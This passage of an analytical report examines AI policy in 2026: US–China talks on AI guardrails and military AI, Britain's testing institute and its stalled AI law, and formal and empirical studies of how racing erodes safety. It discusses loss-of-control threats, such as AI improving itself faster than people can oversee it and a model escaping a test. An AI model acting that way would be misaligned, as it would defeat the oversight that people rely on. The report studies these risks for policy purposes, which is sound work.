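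Reports differ on whether Trump opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation. IANS, relying on notes from the White House press pool, reported "robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) uses the Turkish for "globalist regulation". The difference matters because opposing "robust" regulation would mean opposing strict rules anywhere, including the bills then before Congress, while opposing "globalist" regulation, as he had at the General Assembly, would leave room for American rules.

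Xi also had a different message for each audience. He described the digital economy and AI to the APEC leaders as "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged them to use AI to upgrade their industries. In his meeting with Trump, according to Xinhua, he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remained under human control. Trump, also according to Xinhua, called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. This puts AI in a list of things to trade, but a short summary by the Chinese side may not fully reflect what he said.

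Many reports from Shenzhen said the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave NBC after the meeting. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi thought it was good to have at least minimum guardrails. Asked what "minimum" meant, he replied that they had not got into definitions. B.T.'s *Trump* (2026) also reports this answer, citing Reuters. Xinhua's account does not mention guardrails.

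Trump therefore described a shared opinion, but headline writers presented it as an agreement. Still, his remark was a small change from September, when he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. He made the remark on the same day as his speech against regulation. Without a definition, nobody can say whether the two statements conflict.

### Human control of weapons in 2024 and 2026

The most specific claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed on the military use of AI. In the Reuters report of the interview, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

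Xi had made a narrower agreement with President Biden in Lima in November 2024, when both leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included that affirmation in its written account of the meeting. The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is an interview given by the Treasury secretary, and the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that by 28 November neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

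On paper the new agreement is more ambitious than the 2024 statement, which covers only the use of nuclear weapons. In ordinary military decisions, armed forces gain an advantage from AI that chooses targets or reacts faster than a person can. A government that kept people in charge of all such decisions would give up some of that speed.

Bessent's wording makes the sacrifice easy to avoid. "Any military decisions" would include a drone that picks its own target, while "major military actions" might not. Human involvement is also a weaker standard than human control, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. The 2024 statement is easier to interpret because most people know what it means to decide to use a nuclear weapon. Neither agreement gives either country a way to check what the other does.

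### Chip restrictions during the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been able to use chips they could not import by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes the new limits as a move against such remote access in several countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule started on 19 November, the day of the meeting.

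Bessent saw no contradiction between the restrictions and the talks. He told CNBC that American companies had to keep their technological lead because that lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He also insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions.

Jeffrey Ding had warned that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on safety. The Shenzhen meeting offers little evidence of this in the short term. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. But the chip rule had only just taken effect, and a government that wanted to retaliate could do so quietly, for example by neglecting the AI dialogue. The silence about the November round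 is consistent with quiet retaliation, but also with several more ordinary explanations.

### What the two governments gave up

Nothing Trump and Xi are known to have agreed to in 2026 would require an American or Chinese company to delay a model. An alert comes after an incident, a dialogue takes up officials' time, and the military pledge covers how armed forces use AI, not how companies develop it. By contrast, American companies will probably lose some business because of the chip rule.

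This makes the split between Trump and Bessent smaller than it first looks. Roytburg saw the September talks as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match. Their tone differed, but Trump was refusing limits on development, while Bessent was negotiating over communication, which would not restrict development. Kratsios defended this combination of policies, and Bessent himself wanted to stay ahead. Trump also approved the communication channel within days of its proposal. The most likely explanation is that the administration took the danger seriously enough to want warnings from China, but not seriously enough to accept any slowdown in development.

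Xi gave up even less in public. His appeal for human control imposed no new duties on Chinese developers, and it made him look more responsible than Trump, who was rejecting guardrails. It also did not hurt his effort to loosen the chip controls. His agreement to the alert channel is somewhat better evidence of concern, because China would have to report failures of its own models if the channel worked as Bessent described. China also accepted a dialogue with Washington alone, though it would rather have the UN in charge.

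Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. If she is right, these meetings could have produced little more than small steps. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough in September, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

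Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Another statement about human control would add little, but a published definition of an incident would be progress, because it would let others see when a government had failed to report one. The first genuine alert would be stronger evidence that the leaders take the risk seriously, because the government that sent it would be telling its rival about a failure it could have kept secret.

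## Britain from the Bletchley summit to the Manchester Compact

Two British prime ministers, Rishi Sunak and Andy Burnham, have said plainly that people could lose control of AI. Britain is an American ally and is unlikely to build the leading model itself (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company), so its leaders should find it easier than most to put safety before speed. They have founded a respected testing body and spent heavily on it, but they have not passed a law on frontier AI.

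### The Bletchley Declaration

In a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit, Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, signed its declaration, as did the European Union. The declaration says that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. It also says that the companies building such models have an especially strong responsibility to make them safe.

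The signatories promised to study the risks together, to develop national policies that could differ from one another, and to meet again. They set no deadline and no threshold for a dangerous model. Getting the United States and China to sign the same sentence about catastrophe was a diplomatic success, but that sentence did not require either country to do anything.

On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that governments should help test new models before and after release. This agreement was voluntary too, but it had more practical effect than the declaration because Britain was setting up an organisation to do the testing.

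### An institute with access but no powers

The AI Safety Institute opened that month with £50 million a year and about 100 staff, far more than China's later network had. Bloomberg now describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

Cooperating companies give the institute new models before release. Its researchers look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, and tell the companies what they find. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that they have found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The institute has also recruited strong technical staff while paying less than the private sector. Other national institutes and evaluators in the United States use its free testing software, Inspect.

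But the company can refuse at every stage. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release or disclosure of an incident. Nor does it guarantee action when the institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. The developer then decides whether to release the model, because the institute is not a regulator and nobody else in the British government has a specific power to stop the release.

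### The Paris summit and a new name

By early 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government wanted Britain to become an AI superpower. At the Paris summit on 11 February, Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States did not. Starmer's office said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security.

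Britain's official reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement had some merit. The statement contained much less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration, and some people who worry about such risks thought the whole summit was a missed opportunity. A government that cared a great deal about catastrophe could have refused to sign on those grounds. But the timing makes it plausible that deference to the Trump administration was part of the explanation.

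Three days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The change did little to reduce work on catastrophic risk, since bias was never central to that work, and in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions.

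### The promised AI bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, said more cautiously that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November Kyle said he would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations within about a year.

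In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had put the bill off, partly to align with the Trump administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June they were talking about replacing the narrow bill, which covered only a few companies, with a broader one that would also cover copyright. The change meant another delay of at least a year and brought in many more opponents.

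On 14 September 2026, a committee of members from both Houses of Parliament, less willing to wait than the government, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mostly about discrimination, privacy and people's right to challenge decisions machines make about them, so it is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. However, the committee also objected that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks, according to its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). A law that fixed this to protect human rights would also help against other dangers.

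The business committee's report of 18 November deals with frontier AI directly. Its inquiry had opened in October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, as the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes. The committee found ten gaps in British policy. They include:

- no definition of how much risk is acceptable
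- no legal right of access to models
- no controls on how companies train and use models internally before release
- no mandatory incident reporting
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.

Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as opposition politics.

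### How Washington interrupted British testing

The weakness of a voluntary system became obvious that autumn. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan reported that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. An American official said that the companies were American and that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

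Washington later dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which summarises a Telegraph report of 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had withheld its model before the first report, so the institute probably went without access for longer.

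A third party's request was enough to disrupt British testing, even though no company had objected to it and the British government had done nothing to provoke the dispute. A British law might not have prevented this, because a company facing conflicting demands from two governments could still have obeyed its own. But it would have given Anthropic a legal reason to refuse the White House, or at least to delay the model's release in Britain until the institute had seen it.

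By then the American government was asking more of developers than the British one in at least one respect. Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to the same Straits Times article. If that demand has legal force, the United States has done more than Britain to close one of the ten gaps.

### Burnham's warning of 30 November 2026

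Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" in drawing up a single set of global principles for frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had promised the same audience that he would resist such efforts (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* covers both speeches). But Wingate (2026) reported that same day, in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory measures before release.

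His strongest statement came ten weeks later. On Saturday 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The next day the AI Security Institute (2026) sent him a four-page letter. Its leaders wrote that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was under way (Self, *Burnham*, 2026).

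On the Monday, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself with nobody directing it, and people cannot fully follow the changes or be sure of controlling them. Xi has also asked for AI to stay under human control, but Burnham went further by describing how people might lose that control.

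The path from expert to leader is also unusually clear. Burnham publicly quoted his own government's scientists a day after they wrote to him, and had their letter published, whereas nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether Yao or Xue changed Xi's mind about anything. Burnham probably also listened because an attack that appeared to involve AI tools had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he told MPs November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. As with Mythos in Washington, a danger to computers that people depend on seems to have made a more speculative danger easier to discuss.

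### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the summit he will host that November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
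2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, and governments and the public hear about them.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote that the prime minister had picked up many of his committee's principles (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). That is true of incident reporting and independent checks, but the guardrails do not mention a legal right of access, liability, whistleblowers or releases that cannot be undone. The British government has not yet said whether "step in" means a government's power to halt a model or only a developer's ability to switch it off.

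The institute should provide more detail when it publishes proposed international standards, due before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He has also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Its job is both to pursue AI's opportunities and to manage its risks, so creating it does not settle which will take priority when they conflict.

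The funding is stronger evidence of commitment. The latest Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million, but the new sum also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement gives no separate figure for testing frontier models.

Burnham intends to pass one binding law quickly, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require essential services such as energy, water and health to prepare for attacks and report serious ones within 24 hours, and it would extend the same rules to data centres. These duties fall mainly on the likely victims of an AI-assisted attack, while the company whose model made the attack possible would have no matching duty as a developer. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has meanwhile advised people to open a second bank account.

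Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing dedicated legislation. The G20 works by consensus, so if Britain waits for a compact, Trump will in effect have a veto over when Britain legislates. G20 declarations are also not legally binding. Burnham himself told MPs that the world could not wait until the November 2027 summit to act.

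### Why attention has not produced a binding duty

Ministers have a reasonable argument for seeking international agreement before passing a British law. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models beyond the reach of British law, and a rule that applied only in Britain would not stop a dangerous training run in California. But Britain could still make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers. The European Union has placed duties on the same American developers as a condition of access to its market since August 2025. A British law would also strengthen Burnham's position in negotiations, because he would be asking other countries to accept something Britain had already done.

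Fear of losing investment probably explains more. The Guardian gave it as one of the reasons for the delay in 2025. In September of that year, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the government had concentrated on AI's benefits for growth, though it had taken important steps on national security. The business committee argues that safety rules could help the economy, because people and firms will not adopt AI they distrust. This may be right over ten years, but ministers will get the blame immediately if Britain loses a data centre.

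Deference to Washington is the other obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. It fits the delay of the bill and perhaps the refusal in Paris. It does not fit Burnham's speech at the UN, and it cannot explain why Sunak declined to regulate in 2023, when President Biden was imposing reporting duties on American developers. Dependence on American companies may be a better explanation. The institute needs them to hand over their models voluntarily, and ministers may worry that they would lose the access they already have if they threatened to make it compulsory.

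Ordinary indecision also matters. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) found in October that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

Britain shows that a government can pay close attention to catastrophic risk, seldom describe AI as a race, and still impose no duty on frontier developers. We should therefore be cautious about blaming the absence of rules in the United States entirely on the race with China. But Britain is not a clean test of what happens without a race, because it feels some of the pressure through the United States, as in September, when the White House put American security first and British testing stopped.

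## Why racing might reduce safety: a formal model and two earlier races

Comparing the policies of Britain, the United States and China cannot show what racing alone does to safety, because the countries differ in too many other ways. A formal model can hold those other differences fixed, and older races have ended, so we can look at what went wrong in them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that much of the later work builds on. In it, teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

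### A race between two teams

Each team has a capability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score builds the AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, because no other team turns on an AI.

The teams care about three outcomes:

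- a safe AI of their own, worth 1
- a safe AI built by the rival, worth 1 − e
- a disaster, worth 0 whoever causes it.

Enmity, e, is how much worse a team rates a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a safe victory for the rival is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose both teams know that one of them leads by d. Complete safety lowers a team's score by 1 point, so d also measures how much safety the leader can adopt without falling behind a rival that takes no precautions. If d = 0.2, the leader can adopt a fifth of complete safety.

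The leader's safety then depends on when the rival would find it worthwhile to overtake:

1. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − d.
2. If the rival does this, it wins, and its expected payoff is just under s − d.
3. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the rival can expect s(1 − e).
4. The rival therefore undercuts the leader when s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

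The leader can set its safety level as high as d/e and still win, so if d/e is more than 1, it can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result, though they write Δ for the lead and explain the result in words rather than as an inequality.

| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
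| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the second row, the rival chooses a safety of 0.3, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also work out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. That brings the rival exactly level with the leader, and the model counts a tie as a win for the leader. If the leader became slightly more careful, the rival would win with its safety of 0.3, and the leader's expected payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.18. If the rival became slightly less careful, it would win but gain nothing, since it can already expect 0.3 from losing. So neither team changes its safety level, and the leader goes ahead with a technology that it knows has an even chance of causing a disaster.

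These percentages show the direction in which the risk changes and how a team that fully understands the danger can still accept it. They are not forecasts, because nobody has measured d or e for the United States and China.

### Enmity, leads and the policy dispute

Race framing should raise enmity (e) because it presents a rival's victory as a calamity. Taken literally, Trump's remark that "whoever wins with AI wins" implies an e close to 1, because the loser gets nothing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. But leaders control only part of it, because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, enmity can also be high when the technology is so powerful that losing would endanger a country. By contrast, even bitter rivals developing a new fighter jet would have little reason to cut corners, because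 the winner would gain so little.

The same formula supports the case for a bigger American lead, because doubling the lead, d, does exactly as much good as halving enmity, e. Anthropic's argument for chip controls is in effect an argument about d. But one policy can change both. If chip controls widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the risk would rise from 50% to 62.5%. Controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity, and nobody in the debate has shown that they do.

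Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but the e in step 3 is the rival's, because the rival is deciding whether it can accept the leader's victory. The inequality therefore implies that if the United States is ahead, American safety depends on how much Chinese leaders dread an American win. An American president who promises "global dominance" makes the race more dangerous, even if his own officials are relaxed about China.

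In the model, the front-runner can use its lead only to be more careful, so the model cannot settle whether allied governments would use a lead that way.

### What the teams know about each other

So far both teams have known the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. They draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and μ, so a larger μ means that skill matters more and skipping precautions matters less. For two teams with e = 1, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

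| Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In the model, information about capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. At lower levels of enmity, the race can be safer when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

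Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so the team with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. They call the strength of the link between score and winning "decisiveness". When decisiveness is low, cutting corners improves a team's chances only slightly, so both sides stay careful. In their simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. A team that knows it is far behind may give up, but two teams that know they are close will both cut their precautions sharply.

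The atomic bomb is one of their examples. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. Once the estimates narrowed and a bomb looked achievable, the American government spent heavily on building one. It went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller and others still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had found improbable. The race with Germany cannot explain all the risks, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the project went on taking unnecessary ones after Germany was plainly losing the war.

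They also describe how a false belief about who is ahead can start a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans discovered the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The mistake explains the early American build-up well, but it does less to explain why the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, four years after learning that it was ahead.

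For AI, this means openness can help or hurt, depending on what governments disclose. A rival that learns how close the race is may speed up. Sharing how a model escaped from a test, as the planned American-Chinese incident channel might do, reveals much less about who is ahead and could make both sides more careful. Hype is also dangerous, because leaders who think progress is fast and certain will believe that a small advantage is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against this hype in 2023, noting that experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That reassurance is now outdated, and the race may now be about as decisive as the hype suggested.

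### One winner, costly precautions and a known risk

The model is simple because it assumes that the race has a single winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. These are strong assumptions, since AI companies keep releasing new systems and a company in third place can also cause a catastrophe. In a version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's precautions also count, for up to half of overall safety. This raises the risk because losers tend to be weaker teams that have cut more corners, and because each team benefits less from its own caution and so invests less in it.

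Adding teams also increases the danger whenever all teams know each other's capabilities, because the gap between the best two shrinks. With μ and e both at 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If the teams keep their capabilities secret, adding teams can reduce the danger. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is about 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Jeffrey Ding is therefore right that extra competitors do not always increase the danger, but only for races in which capability matters much more than recklessness. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

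Armstrong and colleagues also assume that any increase in safety slows development. Rendall and colleagues agree that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. The assumption probably holds for delaying a model's release for months of tests, but less obviously for research that makes models do what their users ask, since companies can sell the result.

The third assumption is that every team knows how dangerous its AI is, whereas real developers and governments disagree about the risk. A team that wrongly thinks its technology is safe will cut precautions even without enmity towards its rivals, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious actor may then decide the outcome for everyone. Beliefs about risk can also determine whether there is a race at all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a new model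 by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the danger of a disaster. They can race for ever only if the risk is low. Armstrong's model, by contrast, does not let teams slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back, which is a point in favour of openness.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which teams must complete a number of steps. Safe teams spend resources on precautions and move at normal speed, while unsafe teams move faster but risk a setback. If the finish is near, unsafe teams tend to win at society's expense, and rules that enforce safety help. A blanket rule does no good when fear of a setback is enough to keep teams careful, or when the benefits of getting the technology early outweigh a small risk. A risk of mass deaths would have to be tiny for those benefits to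 outweigh it. The model is a better guide to when ordinary AI products need rules than to when catastrophic risks do.

### Laggards and the temptation to gamble

The most serious challenge to the argument for a bigger lead comes from models that follow a race over time. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and others found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. A capable laggard that dreads losing has less reason to wait, because it expects to lose if it plays safe.

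In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested something similar on 338 people. Participants raced in pairs, each repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. Players who won or tied risked a setback. The risk rose the more often they had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group. Every race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

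Whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90% made no detectable difference to players' choices, although the researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The opponent's previous choice mattered most. If the opponent had just chosen the unsafe option, the odds that a player would choose it too were about 80 to 90% higher in the fullest statistical models.

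The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made unsafe choices less likely for players who had just chosen safely, but this result was only barely significant in one model and not significant in another. Among players who had just taken a risk, being ahead if anything went with taking another. The researchers also turned to these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Still, the finding about opponents is robust across their models, and it is the more useful one for policy. It suggests that one side's visible corner-cutting invites the other's, and that visible restraint may do the opposite. (The setback in this game hurt only the player who took the risk, so it cannot tell us how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone.)

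### Whether talk of a race can create one

The models assume that a race already exists. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, argue that describing AI as a race creates a risk separate from that of an actual race. If American leaders announce that they must beat China, Chinese leaders have reason to fear an American victory and speed up. American officials can then point to the Chinese effort as proof that they were right. Both governments end up racing, though neither was at first. It also becomes harder for anyone in either government to suggest slowing down or cooperating.

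Essays from Cambridge University make the same point about the phrase "arms race". According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the phrase is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies this point to countries' self-interest. People who favour racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but that holds only if a country's choice has no effect on its rival's. If racing makes the rival more likely to race, the country should compare a race between both with a slower contest that both might have kept to.

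The argument is plausible, and the missile build-up after Khrushchev's boast is roughly what it predicts. But it is hard to prove for AI, because the companies would have competed anyway. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing games about AI development, found that races can arise purely between companies, especially when governments leave them alone and ignore the risks. Race talk can also follow real competition instead of causing it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh say the rhetoric partly reflects real changes in strategy, such as China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

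Experiments on the framing itself are rare. In a survey described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers told all the American respondents that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then gave some of them a short article to read. One version urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and barely changed respondents' views. Another, which quoted Elon Musk, warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and it reduced agreement with more military AI spending by 27%. This suggests that warnings can weaken support for a race more easily than nationalism can strengthen it. But the nationalist article may have had little effect because it repeated what respondents had just been told.

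In an experiment in late 2021, described in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States with different messages about AI and an invitation to an online seminar. Stories, whether about competition with China or about a man whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, increased clicks and sign-ups by 30% compared with an email that only introduced the organisation. Legislators of both parties were as interested in ethical problems as in competition. So politicians don't seem to need a race to make them pay attention to AI, although clicking a link is weak evidence of how they would vote.

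Neither experiment asked people to choose between safety and speed after hearing about a race. The claim that race framing raises e is therefore still a guess about psychology, though a reasonable one, and much of the policy argument depends on it.

### Competition in protein research

The best measurements of how racing affects careful work come from biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this competition using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit the structures they find. The archive is unusually well suited to this because it includes objective quality scores for every structure, such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve, and scientists can't improve these scores by writing a more persuasive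 paper.

Hill and Stein estimated how attractive each of 20,434 structures would have looked to a scientist before the work began. They used what was already known about the protein, such as its type, its organism and the number of earlier papers on it, to predict how often other researchers would cite the result. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

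The promising protein structures were about 60% more likely than the others to have teams racing to finish them. Scientists finished them about two and a half months faster, but the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Much of the quality gap remained even among projects led by the same scientist, so it can't be explained only by careless scientists choosing the promising structures.

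But important proteins might also be harder to study, which would lower quality even without a race. Hill and Stein therefore used structural-genomics groups as a comparison, because these scientists had little reason to hurry. The groups are publicly funded to fill gaps in the catalogue of known proteins, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. If difficulty were the whole explanation, their work should get worse on promising proteins by as much as other scientists' work does.

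The structural-genomics groups' work also got worse on more promising proteins, but by much less. On the least promising proteins, their work was similar in quality to that of the other scientists, and the gap grew with the protein's promise. After subtracting the structural-genomics groups' decline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened projects by more than four months. They consider the quality estimate cautious because the structural-genomics groups may compete a little too.

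In an experiment, they also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that another team was almost certainly working on it and others that almost certainly nobody else was. Those told of a rival expected to finish in 11 months, while the others expected to take 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions, including repeating the main experiments. In a wider survey of more than 8,000 researchers, scientists with a rival planned to spend less time in every field tested and to do fewer checks in nearly all of them.

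In the survey, having a rival cut the planned time by a third but hardly changed the list of checks. If AI developers behave similarly, race pressure may shorten the time for safety tests without removing any from the schedule. Outsiders would find this much harder to detect than a cancelled test.

The comparison group also weakens the assumption that care always slows work down. Structural-genomics groups deposited their structures about a year sooner on average than other scientists did, with no loss of quality. The comparison favors them because they mostly studied simpler proteins and rarely stopped to write a paper, but it shows that a team can save time without cutting precautions.

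Scientists can at least partly repair rushed work in biology. When later teams studied the same proteins again, they closed about three quarters of the gap in quality that Hill and Stein estimate racing had caused. An improvement usually requires a whole new experiment, so Hill and Stein estimate the cost at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. Nobody can undo a catastrophe by repeating the work. The study is therefore strong evidence that races make careful people hurry, but much weaker evidence of how they behave when a mistake could kill them.

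### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

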